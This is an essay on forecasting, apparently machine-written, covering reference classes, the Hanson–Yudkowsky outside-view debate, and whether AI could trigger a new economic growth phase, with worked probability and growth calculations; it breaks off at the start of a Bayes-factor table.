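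Hanson thought this condition far too strict. He suggested that supposedly unprecedented events could be given a reference class made up of past predictions of events that the forecaster had called unprecedented. Someone could count how many of these predictions came true and how long they took, using a regression to allow for other features of the predictions. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had a good idea of what such data would show when he chose the class. He asked why the class should not be predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. No list of cases existed either, so whoever compiled one would have to decide which predictions counted, and would most easily remember those that suited the thesis.

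Researchers can reduce that bias by fixing the rules for inclusion before they look at the outcomes. A harder problem is that Hanson's class would measure how reliable forecasters are, not how often unprecedented events occur. Nobody predicted the industrial growth phase two centuries in advance, so it would not appear among the successes.

The argument resumed in 2008, when Hanson presented his growth phases on his blog and warned readers to expect excuses for why the next transition would be an exception. Yudkowsky answered with an imaginary dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). In it, Plato argues that waking follows sleep just as sleep follows waking, so life must follow death. His opponent objects that death is not much like sleep. Plato accuses him of taking the inside view, like a software manager who insists that his project is different. The opponent then asks why life should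 not be compared to a candle, which burns out and does not relight itself. Yudkowsky argues that if several reference classes seem equally natural and give opposite answers, none of them is likely to produce a good forecast.

His other example is the first Moon landing. Engineers had no earlier landings to count, but they worked out in advance which of countless possible designs would succeed. In the dialogue, Plato replies that people trust engineers' calculations because they have often succeeded before. This is a better argument than Yudkowsky seems to allow, because a method can have a track record even when the event is new. Engineers had tested the physics and most of the components. Nobody has a comparable record of calculating when a technology will change the growth rate of the world economy.

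In *Parsing The Parable* (2008), Hanson replied that he had not claimed his outside view was the only or best one, or that it should override every inside view. He thought the two methods were usually about equally valuable. He agreed that outside views become less useful as uncertainty grows, because analysts have to choose the cases, variables and model. But he argued that uncertainty also weakens inside views, because forecasters have to pick a few factors out of many and guess their values. He therefore saw no general rule that greater uncertainty favours inside views.

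### Reference class tennis

By 2010, Yudkowsky was calling the problem "reference class tennis". Taw, a user of the forum LessWrong, had dismissed belief in the Singularity, by which Yudkowsky usually meant an explosive improvement in machine intelligence. Taw classed it with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, and put their success rate at 0%. Hanson's class consisted of sudden accelerations in growth, which made another one seem likely. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design. He complained that whatever happened, people could say afterwards that the event had always belonged to the class that matched it.

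The three classes conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Taw's class measures how reliable prophets are. If prophets have no special insight, their prophecies have a Bayes factor of 1, which leaves a forecaster's probability at the base rate rather than lowering it to zero. Even if fifty out of fifty prophecies had failed, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1 in 52 chance of coming true.

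Yudkowsky's class contains two events in about four billion years. If the yearly chance is constant, the chance of another in the next century is about 1 in 20 million. He would not use the class that way, because his comparison is about how different the world might be afterwards. Of the three classes, only Hanson's is much help in estimating the date.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Hanson called it unfair to describe him as trying to end the discussion, since he had spent years answering arguments about AI. He also said that inside and outside views differ by degree, with outside views relying more on features that are easy to observe and known to be useful, and inside views relying more on hidden features and longer chains of inference. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson did not usually try to halt debate. He proposed listing the underlying events without labels such as "singularity"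 and asking how much we can learn from them about the new case. He thought the inference from agriculture to self-improving AI would then look weak.

Hanson makes a matching demand of the other side in *Vet Abstractions*, which advises testing an abstract idea on known examples before relying on it. His main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they lack such testing. The two demands are compatible. The term "growth phase" covers both farming and industry despite the large differences between them, and "self-improvement" may cover things that differ just as much, such as a program that speeds up its own code and an economy that doubles every month.

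### The weak inside view

In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), Yudkowsky proposes instead to reason about causes but draw only qualitative conclusions, and only when the causes point strongly in one direction. His example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, which was produced by human engineers thinking at human speed. If much better minds running a million times faster took over the work, progress should speed up, though he would not say by how much. He thought it reasonable to extend the trend to 2015, because the same kind of engineers would still be doing the work. Extending it past the arrival of the faster minds would mean assuming that the trend did not depend on its causes.

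A commenter objected that engineers already used computers to design chips, and that each generation of chips needed more machine intelligence just to keep the same pace. New problems could therefore offset much of the gain from faster thinking. The commenter added that companies that bet on progress faster or slower than Moore's law had done badly, while people who relied on the law had done well. A millionfold speedup in thinking might outweigh the growing difficulty, but a twofold speedup might not, so even this qualitative conclusion depends on roughly how large the speedup is.

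Another commenter complained that a prediction without a date can never be wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he could not just invent a date. His method is therefore of limited use in forecasting the next phase transition. It may support the claim that AGI would raise the growth rate, but it does not show when anyone will build AGI. Someone who is 90% sure that AGI would quickly cause a transition, but gives AGI a 10% chance by 2040, should put the chance of an AGI-driven transition by about then at only 9%.

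Yudkowsky also asked Hanson how surprised he would be if his sequence of growth phases did not continue. Hanson put the chance that it would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. This large allowance for error covers a next phase that is much faster or slower than the sequence suggests, as well as no next phase at all.

### Using several classes and naming the method

Luke Muehlhauser, in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), proposed escaping reference class tennis by using several classes, weighted by relevance. Someone choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and how much they usually like Asian food, then adjust the result for something specific. If they had just eaten miracle fruit, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, they should expect to enjoy the restaurant less. Muehlhauser also suggested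 saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that other classes exist.

People can argue about weights as easily as about classes, and can still choose them to suit a conclusion. But with weights, each side has to state how much the other's cases should count, and a third person can see whether the forecast depends on that choice. Davidson did something similar when he published several weightings of his clocks. The method still needs decent reference classes. *Multitudinous outside views*, a later LessWrong post, criticizes people for continuing to use classes that work badly because they cannot find a better one.

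In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that only about 20% of uses of the term “outside view” involved reference classes. People also applied it to extrapolating trends, trusting surveys, dismissing ideas that sounded like science fiction, and moving forecasts later because AI enthusiasts tend to exaggerate. These other methods gained credibility from experiments that had tested only reference-class forecasting. Kokotajlo objects that people who corrected for enthusiasts' exaggeration chose the size of the correction by intuition and did not look for biases in the other direction.

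Kokotajlo also disputes the common practice of making one estimate with outside-view methods and another with inside-view methods, then averaging them with intuitive weights. He says forecasting tournaments do not support this. He would have people drop both terms and name the method they are using, such as a reference class, an analogy, a trend or a guess.

One reviewer of Kokotajlo's post thought it better to ask people what they mean by "outside view" than to ban a useful term. Another reader kept "inside view" and "outside view" for a broad contrast between looking for mechanisms and looking for patterns. Even if the terms are kept, it helps to specify which method a growth forecast uses. Erdil uses a reference class of two completed phases, Roodman extrapolates a trend, and a forecaster who adopts the median of an expert survey defers to other people. The experiments on shopping and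 essays are most relevant to Erdil's method, but they involved far more than two cases.

### How to check a reference class

A reference class is more trustworthy if somebody chose it before knowing what forecast it would give, if its members resemble one another at least as much as they resemble the new case, and if other plausible classes lead to similar forecasts.

| Reference class | Chosen before the answer was known? | How alike are the cases? | Do other plausible classes agree? |
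|---|---|---|---|
| A student's earlier essays | Yes, it is the obvious class | Very alike | Probably, since other students are late too |
| Railway projects | Yes | Similar work, but overruns vary widely | Roughly: bridges and roads also overrun |
| Growth phases, measured in doublings | No, Hanson knew the lengths of the phases | Similar in doublings, very different in years and causes | No, the result depends heavily on the clock |
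| Davidson's ambitious technologies | Partly, but he picked 11 successes | Very different goals | Within a factor of about two, but several figures are only upper limits |
| Prophecies of a new world | No | Very different kinds of belief | No |

Almost everyone who chooses a class of growth phases now already knows the history, which can bias the choice. Forecasters can partly correct for this by writing down a rule for inclusion and accepting every case that fits, even the inconvenient ones. They can also check how much the estimate changes when each case is left out in turn. Erdil's estimate holds up fairly well on this test, since it changes little without foraging.

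Fitting past data does not settle the choice either. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* discusses models that pass all the same statistical tests but make very different predictions. The clocks based on doublings and on years of human life are a simple example, since both fit past growth phases fairly well. History has too few transitions to choose between them, so a forecaster should treat the gap between their forecasts as part of the uncertainty.

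Some reference classes by definition exclude the event being forecast. One defender of long-range outside views pointed to past fears that coal or food would run out and stop growth. Anyone who had ignored the details and looked at other twenty-year periods since 1800 would have correctly predicted continued growth of 2% or 3%. This is a good answer to predictions of collapse, but every period since 1800 belongs to the industrial phase, so the class cannot contain a transition out of it.

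Even so, a long run of ordinary growth does not justify putting the chance of a transition at zero. By Laplace's rule, eleven twenty-year periods without a transition give a 1 in 13 chance, or about 8%, of one in the next twenty years. Erdil's model gives about 6% for twenty years at 3% growth. The two figures are not independent, since both use the absence of a transition since 1800.

### The record of technology and AI forecasts

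Detailed forecasts of technology can identify an obstacle correctly and still get the numbers wrong. Muehlhauser cites processor speeds, which stopped following their old trend around 2004. That trend had survived several changes of technology, so an outside view would have extended it, but there were physical reasons to expect chips to run into problems with power and heat. A commenter suspected hindsight and asked whether anyone had predicted this.

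A researcher working for Muehlhauser then reviewed the semiconductor industry's official roadmaps. Engineers had recognised the main causes, several kinds of leaking current, well in advance and had accurately predicted when they would become serious. They warned that some kinds of progress might stall between 2003 and 2005, but the researcher found nobody who had predicted that it would. The roadmaps from 2001 to 2005 kept projecting processor speeds that proved far too high, and the industry cut them sharply only in the 2007 edition. The industry described those figures as targets, not predictions, which may excuse some of the error. This supports Yudkowsky's advice to trust causal reasoning more for the direction of change than for the numbers.

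Forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake about AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores their forecasts, including those on four measures of AI progress. AI systems achieved one of these, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across all four measures, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

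The experts did better here, but they too were surprised. Much the same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they are not independent tests. If they count as a single observation, the Bayes factor in favour of the experts' view of AI progress is about 2.5. That is a reason to give less weight to superforecasters' scepticism about the pace of AI, but it is much weaker evidence against base rates, since the scores do not show which methods the participants used.

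*AI 2027*, the best-known detailed scenario, has erred in the other direction. Published in 2025 by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, it describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. When Lifland and Kokotajlo updated their grading of the scenario in July 2026, they found that progress had been slower than it predicted. Such an error may not change the date by much. If progress ran at two thirds of the expected speed, a milestone three years away would take four and a half. The scenario would still be far closer to the truth than a median of 250 years, provided it is right about what causes what.

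Early grades can show whether AI systems improve on schedule, but they cannot test most of that account, since a growth transition also requires those systems to speed up research and production across the world economy and to keep doing so. Steady growth would not refute the scenario, because in Hanson's picture a new phase hardly affects total output until a year or two before it dominates.

A good record on short-range questions can even be misleading about rare events. Someone who predicted "no transition this year" every year since 1800 would have been right more than 220 times in a row. If the true hazard had been 0.3% a year, roughly what Erdil's model implies at present growth rates, the chance of such a run would still have been about one half. The run therefore favours the belief that a transition will never come over a hazard of 0.3% a year by a Bayes factor of only about 2.

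## Weighing the evidence about a particular technology

Someone who expects a particular technology to start a new growth phase has to show that it will work by some date, that it can replace or multiply whatever now limits growth, and that it will keep growing quickly as it spreads. Electricity worked and spread almost everywhere, but on Hanson's account it did not change the growth rate.

Impressive demonstrations are often weak evidence that an economic transition is near, because people see them about as often when one is not. In his 2023 Overcoming Bias post *AI risk again*, Hanson counts a burst of anxiety about automation roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s. Each time, machines showed new abilities and many people feared that they would soon do all human work, which did not happen. An industry that is already large and still doubling every year is better evidence,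 because such growth is rare within a growth phase.

### How a transition would first appear

Erdil expects less than half a doubling of warning before a new phase. He notes that industry was not growing particularly fast in 1400 compared with anything else.

A calculation shows why the warning could be so short. Suppose one sector produces 1% of world output and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3% a year. World growth in the first year is 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 3%, or about 4%, which is well within the normal range.

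| Years from the start | Sector's share of output | World growth over the following year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 6.9% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 13% | 15% |
| 5 | 22% | 24% |
| 6 | 35% | 37% |
| 7 | 51% | 53% |

After two years the sector lifts world growth above 6%, and after about seven it makes up half the economy. A sector that started at 0.1% of output would take a little over ten years to reach that share, still less than half the time world product takes to double at 3% growth.

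All this depends on the sector continuing to double each year. If it doubles for three years and then grows by 20% a year, world growth falls back from 6.6% to about 4.2%, and the episode was a boom rather than the start of a transition.

Most booms end. In official American figures, five industries, including chemicals, machinery and plastics, grew at least 1.4 times as fast as the economy between 1947 and 1973. Four of them grew more slowly than the economy from 1973 to 2016. The internet is a more dramatic case. According to Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion, and then its growth slowed tenfold. Five more yearly doublings would have taken it to about $26 trillion, but it is still below $10 trillion.

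Hanson explained in 1998 why this tends to happen. Production needs many inputs, such as land, energy, skilled people and official permits, and whichever improves most slowly becomes a bottleneck. Even free electricity would have only a small effect at first, because most of what consumers pay for is delivery. Competition also uses up part of the gain. When a technology makes some projects very profitable, investors race to be first and start each project as soon as it promises an ordinary return. To raise growth much, a technology has to improve even the worst investments that people still think worth making, which means improving almost every kind of capital.

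The AI industry is now large enough, and growing fast enough, to be a possible early warning of a phase transition. In April 2025, Erdil put its revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars a year. In August 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, and The Business Times reported more than $40 billion for OpenAI. The two companies' combined revenue is about 0.1% of world product, though revenue overstates a company's contribution to output because it includes the cost of what the company buys from others. The internet industry was at a similar point in the mid-1990s and kept doubling for about five more years.

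A sector of that size adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to world growth even while it doubles every year, so steady growth figures are weak evidence against a transition in the 2030s. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) reports that the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in the economy and found none. Davidson concluded that such growth was unlikely within about twenty years but that the search was much less informative about later dates. By the arithmetic above, even twenty years overstates how far ahead the search is informative, because a sector that doubles every year can go from almost invisible to dominant in ten.

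Hanson doubts that AI would take people by surprise in this way. AI Impacts reports that he thinks AI progress is unlikely to come in lumps large enough to arrive without much warning, and that human-level AI is probably at least a century away. In 2022, Erdil gave a 65% chance that AI would be the cause if a transition came within about a hundred years. He could not tell a plausible story about any other technology in sight, but he reserved most of the remaining 35% for one that nobody could see yet.

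### Dating AI by the computation it needs

Many forecasts of early AI start from the computing power of the brain. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites Kurzweil, who in 1999 put the brain's capacity at around 10¹⁶ operations per second, applied Moore's law and predicted human-level AI in 2029.

Cotra's biological anchors forecast, which Erdil was answering in 2022, is a more elaborate version of the same idea. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, using comparisons with a human lifetime of learning and with all of animal evolution. She then estimated when cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets would make such a training run affordable. In Karnofsky's summary, the probability that transformative AI arrives by 2036 is above 10%, and it rises to one half by 2055 and to four fifths by the end of the century.

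Forecasts of this kind are very sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing power. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses 10¹⁵ operations per second, while *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses 10²⁰ to 10²¹. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years. At that pace, a machine that performs 10²⁰ operations per second would take about 40 years to become as cheap as one that performs 10¹⁵ is today.

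Having enough computation doesn't guarantee a program that can use it, and even a capable program might not transform the economy. Erdil concentrated on the second possibility. He agreed that the world of 2022 looked most like one two to five doublings away from a transition, which he considered only a little later than Cotra's dates. But he thought the step from a large enough training run to faster world growth was too uncertain for this evidence to outweigh the base rate.

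Cotra then moved her own median in the opposite direction, from about 2050 to about 2040, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022).

Forecasts based on what current software can't do have also misled people. In 2013, the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could take over a task only if programmers could plan for every contingency. Epoch AI points out that later methods, above all generative AI, made that assumption obsolete. Software's current weaknesses are therefore poor evidence about the 2040s, though better evidence about next year.

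### What AI systems could do by 2026

Forecasters now have direct measurements of AI as well as comparisons with the brain. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. Several later estimates suggest that the horizon doubles about every four months.

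Sarma and colleagues propose concrete events that should make people reconsider forecasts of slow progress. One is an AI system independently completing software projects that take several weeks. Two working weeks are 80 hours, about 2.3 doublings above 16 hours. If the 50% horizon kept doubling every four months from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview, it would reach 80 hours around the end of the year.

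METR may not be able to tell when this happens, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Other tests also become less useful over time. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release, and some benchmarks have leaked into training data.

A success rate of 50% also falls well short of what most employers need. If a job consists of five tasks in a row, each with a 50% chance of success, and any failure ruins the result, the chance of completing the job is about 3%. Most of METR's tasks are in software, where a program can often check the answer, so long horizons on those tasks may not carry over to jobs where goals are vague and mistakes do serious damage.

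Self-driving cars struggled with reliability in unusual conditions. Several large car companies promised cars by 2021 that could drive without human help in set conditions. In 2016, Allyn-Feuer predicted that the endless variety of rare traffic situations would prevent this, and by his account it did. Supporters of mRNA vaccines against Covid were right. In June 2020, Allyn-Feuer judged it likely that these vaccines would prove highly effective and reach large numbers of people late that year. The vaccine developers already had candidates and needed to test and manufacture them, whereas the car companies still had to solve problems they could not list in advance. AI that writes software is more like the vaccines when somebody can specify and test the program, and otherwise more like the cars.

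### Can AI research speed itself up?

The forecasts with the shortest timelines depend on AI systems that do AI research. Better systems would then find improvements faster, and those improvements would produce still better systems. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasts of slow progress would need revision if AI systems substantially automated more than half of AI research.

The laboratories that build the leading systems can best measure that share. But Sarma and colleagues warn that a laboratory may be reluctant to publish it on its own, for fear of competitors, regulators and bad publicity. Outsiders would then have to infer the share from indirect signs, which is far less reliable.

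Erdil doesn't expect AI research to be much easier to automate than remote work in general. A researcher's job includes many messy details that people leave out when they describe it as writing code and reasoning about experiments. An AI system could therefore write excellent code long before it could replace a researcher.

Even if AI did speed up research, it might not create a self-sustaining loop. Suppose that 10% more research effort eventually makes AI software 3.2% more efficient, a ratio of 0.32, which Erdil and Besiroglu cite for technology in the whole American economy. The same computers can then run 3.2% more AI researchers, whose work makes the software another 1% more efficient. The next round adds 0.3%, and the gains keep shrinking, for a total of about 4.7%. If the ratio were above 1, each round would be larger than the last. The ratio for AI software may well be higher than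 for the whole economy, but Erdil thinks that researchers understand software efficiency poorly.

He also doubts that extra thinking alone would be enough. Experiments need computing power, and many important improvements to AI software seem to work only in very large systems, so a million artificial researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would soon have to wait for results. He considers these arguments fairly weak. In 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that within the next decade AI algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled.

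### Why AI might restart accelerating growth

The economic argument starts from the feedback loop between output, population and ideas, which broke when richer people began to have fewer children. Davidson argues that machines able to do all human work would restore the loop, because people could invest output in more AI workers and get more ideas from them. This argument does not need a sudden breakthrough in software.

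Erdil and Besiroglu express this in two equations:

Y = A · K^β

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) · I^λ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is the capital stock, which now includes AI workers, and I is research investment. The exponent φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ measures how much extra research helps. In the long run, doubling research investment multiplies the level of technology by 2^(λ/φ), so doubling both capital and research investment multiplies output by 2^(β + λ/φ). If β + λ/φ exceeds 1, output more than doubles, so investment can more than double in the next round, and growth accelerates.

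If λ/φ is 0.32, as estimated from American data, growth accelerates whenever β is above 0.68. The usual assumption is that β equals 1, because twice as many identical factories and workers should produce twice as much. Once the effect of new ideas is included, doubling all inputs then multiplies output by 2.5. Growth can therefore accelerate even if ideas become much harder to find, provided that machines can replace people.

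Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could exceed 30% a year without any new technology, simply because AI workers are cheap to build. With standard values for the American economy, this requires

cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, hardware prices in 2023 implied a cost of about $15,000 per worker, and a savings rate of 20% would be enough. If the brain performs 10¹⁶, the cost rises to $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produce. At the 10²⁰ that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume, each worker would cost $1.5 billion. The disagreement about the brain thus affects both when AI becomes affordable and how much growth it could produce. The calculation also leaves out the price of robot bodies and assumes that a sudden demand for chips would not make them more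 expensive.

Davidson estimates a probability of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time to affect growth this century, and a probability of more than one third that it would then cause growth above 30% a year. Multiplying the two gives his overall probability of more than 10% for such growth by 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about one half, although they warn against placing much confidence in that number.

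Other economists doubt that growth models can support such conclusions. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, an economist debating Besiroglu argues that every growth model leaves things out, and that an omission that is harmless at 3% growth may be decisive at 30%. Besiroglu replies that growth has already accelerated enormously since the first farmers. That history shows that the growth rate can change greatly, but it does little to show that these models describe the next change.

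### What remains slow when some work becomes free

Economists such as Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have built models in which the tasks that machines can't do hold back the rest. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) compares the economy to a car whose weakest parts limit its top speed, even if other parts could handle 300 miles an hour. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so even if AI made all software free, the direct gain would be small.

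Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for the size of such gains. Suppose output requires many different tasks, and machines make all but a fraction f of them practically free. All the remaining labour and capital can then move to the tasks that are left, and output rises by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly one task substitutes for another. The further ρ is below zero, the more the slow tasks hold back the total. Erdil and Besiroglu take a plausible range of −1.2 to −0.14 from studies of how machines substitute for labour.

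| Tasks that machines can't do cheaply | Output multiplied by, if ρ = −0.5 | If ρ = −1 | If ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 64 | 16 | 8 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 32 |

Free software corresponds to the top row and adds only 3% to 6% to output. Automating half of all tasks would add much more, even with severe bottlenecks. But these are one-off increases, so their effect on growth depends on how long they take. A fourfold rise adds about 15% a year if it happens in ten years and less than 5% a year if it takes thirty. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of machine work. If AI provided only nine times as much input for each task as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

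Computers provided an early example of such a bottleneck. Hanson noted in 1998 that hardware was getting cheaper very fast, but the cost of training people who understood both the technology and the work computers were meant to help with could not fall as quickly. The shortage of such people limited how much computers added to the wider economy.

According to the blog essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, the optimists would add digital workers, whose number grows with investment, to the model of Jones and Tonetti, because the slow growth of the human workforce is the main drag on the economy in that model. The dispute is therefore partly about whether AI is a tool that lowers the cost of coding but leaves the bottleneck in place, or a worker that removes the bottleneck by learning whichever task is scarce. Present systems are a mixture of the two, so measurements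 of coding alone can't settle the dispute.

Some bottlenecks might last for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* observes that industries with slow productivity growth tend to account for a growing share of spending, and that many of them are public or subsidised bodies with little reason to change. The more efficient AI becomes, the more spending shifts towards these industries. Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* suggests that research funding could also be a bottleneck, because companies pay for research in the expectation of a temporary monopoly on the results. If AI produced inventions so quickly that each became obsolete almost immediately, investors might stop funding them. Competition between language models may be an early sign of this.

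Governments could also prevent explosive growth through regulation. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely, because every country would have to give up a huge economic and military advantage for decades. They cite Britain, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Britain had repealed the bans by the 1840s. This shows that one country could not keep its technology to itself, but not whether many countries could agree to restrict a technology that all of them feared.

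### How long adoption takes

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread much as earlier technologies did. They separate the invention of a method, its development into useful products and the wider adoption of those products. An example in the law journal Jotwell is a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and law firms that come to rely on the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor say that most of the recent progress has been in invention, and that large-scale adoption has hardly begun. In slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan therefore expects the transformative effects to unfold over decades.

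This is the most direct objection to forecasts based on benchmarks, because a time horizon of 16 hours measures only invention. The objection is weaker against AI that can manage its own adoption. A law firm needs years to retrain its staff and reorganise its work around a new tool, but a new firm made up mostly of AI workers would have no staff to retrain. AI revenue also grew from tens of billions of dollars to more than a hundred billion in about sixteen months, which suggests that adoption is faster than it was for many earlier technologies, although this revenue is still a tiny share of the economy.

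Erdil's 2025 forecast falls between the two positions. He gave a median of about twenty years until AI could do all work that can be done remotely, and about a 30% chance of this within ten. He chose revenue as his main indicator because nobody knows how impressive an AI system has to be before it can replace an office worker. Jobs that can be done from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in wages in the United States. The worldwide figure is roughly $20 trillion, allowing for the smaller share of such jobs in other countries. He then asked when the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, would reach that level.

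Erdil's answer depended on which trend he extended. At a constant percentage growth rate, it would take seven to eight years. But Nvidia's annualized revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion each quarter since early 2023, and at that pace it would take about 250 years. As a compromise, Erdil preferred a path in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling of revenue.

Newer figures are evidence against the straight line. According to Fortune, Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, 106% more than a year earlier. Its annualized revenue therefore rose by almost $200 billion in a year, compared with the $80 billion that the straight line implied. If revenue kept growing by 106% a year, it would reach $20 trillion in about five and a half years, around the beginning of 2032. If the growth rate instead fell smoothly by 30% with each doubling, it would take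 about 18 years, until around 2044. After one year, the figures are thus consistent with both Erdil's median and the much earlier date that he considered unlikely. Revenue will have to double a few more times before the two forecasts differ clearly.

Erdil checked his estimate by comparing the supply of chips with the number of human brains. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, the equivalent of about four million brains at 10¹⁵ each. If prices keep falling and people spend $10 trillion a year on computing, total computing capacity in twenty years would be about ten times that of all human brains. Erdil expects AI to need at least as much computation as the workers it replaces, because its advantage over people shrinks as tasks become harder. He notes that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic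 but less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching and writing a report. The comparison with brains would also fail if the figure of 10¹⁵ were wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

Automating office work might not bring fast growth immediately. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts Erdil's median for American growth above 5% between 2055 and 2060, ten to fifteen years after his median for the automation of remote work. In 2022, he expected only three months between the widespread deployment of advanced AI and a transformed economy, though he was forecasting slightly different events.

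### Multiplying ten conditions

When a forecast depends on several conditions, a natural method is to estimate the probability of each and multiply them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used this method to estimate the chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour. They estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier conditions had been met.

| Condition | Probability |
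|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for one person's work | 16% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
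| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of all the conditions gives 0.4%. The first five alone give 1.1%, so removing the risk of wars, pandemics, depressions and regulation would raise the estimate by less than one percentage point.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying almost any ten probabilities gives a low number. Being moderately too pessimistic about each step would also make the total much too low. If the chance of failure at every step were half what they estimate, so that a 60% chance of success became 80% and a 40% chance became 70%, the overall probability would be 12%, thirty times their estimate.

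The conditions may also share a cause. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 25% chance. The average chance for any one step is 57.5%, and multiplying ten of these averages together gives 0.4%. But the true chance that all ten succeed is 17%, nearly all of it from the case where progress is easy. A forecaster can avoid this mistake by estimating how likely each step is if the earlier ones have succeeded. In this example, the second step has a 76% chance and the chances of later steps rise toward 90%, because each success makes it more likely that progress is easy.

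Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that they accounted for the dependence between steps. They assume that companies would build chip factories and power stations much faster in a world on its way to AGI, and that war and regulation would become more likely. The second adjustment shows that dependence can lower a forecast as well as raise it. Yet they give only a 60% chance of good robots in a world where researchers already have cheap AI that learns faster than people and could work on robot design. That seems low, although twenty years is a short time to develop robots and build them in large numbers.

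The outcome they forecast is also harder to reach than a growth transition. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula implies that automating three quarters of all tasks could multiply output sixteenfold, so growth might accelerate greatly without robots that can do nearly everything. A chain of conditions gives the probability of only one route to an outcome, and the probabilities of the other routes have to be added.

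None of the ten conditions has reached its deadline, but there is some evidence about several. The time horizons that METR measures have grown since 2023, which should raise the probability that researchers will find the necessary algorithms, and Nvidia's sales show that chip production can expand quickly. No war, pandemic or depression has stopped that expansion so far. If those three risks are spread evenly over the period to 2043, the years that have passed without such a disruption raise the overall estimate by only about a tenth.

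Even if the conditions for algorithms and chip production were now certain to be met, the total would rise only from 0.4% to 1.4%. The lowest remaining probability is the 16% for running costs, which rests on the assumption that the brain performs at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Someone who believed the figure was 10¹⁵ might raise that probability to 80%, which would bring the total to about 7%.

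## Combining the base rate with the evidence

Erdil's model of growth phases gives about a 14% chance of a transition within the next two doublings of world product, or roughly 47 years at 3% growth. Evidence about AI, or any other technology, changes that probability by the same rule as at the bus stop:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The 13.6% probability of a transition within two doublings corresponds to odds of about 1 to 6.4, so evidence with a Bayes factor of about 6 would make such a transition as likely as not. Shorter periods start from a lower probability, so reaching even odds requires stronger evidence, with a factor of about 13 for a transition within one doubling and about 26 for one within half a doubling.

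| Bayes factor | Within half a doubling (12 years) | Within one doubling (23 years) | Within two doublings (47 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
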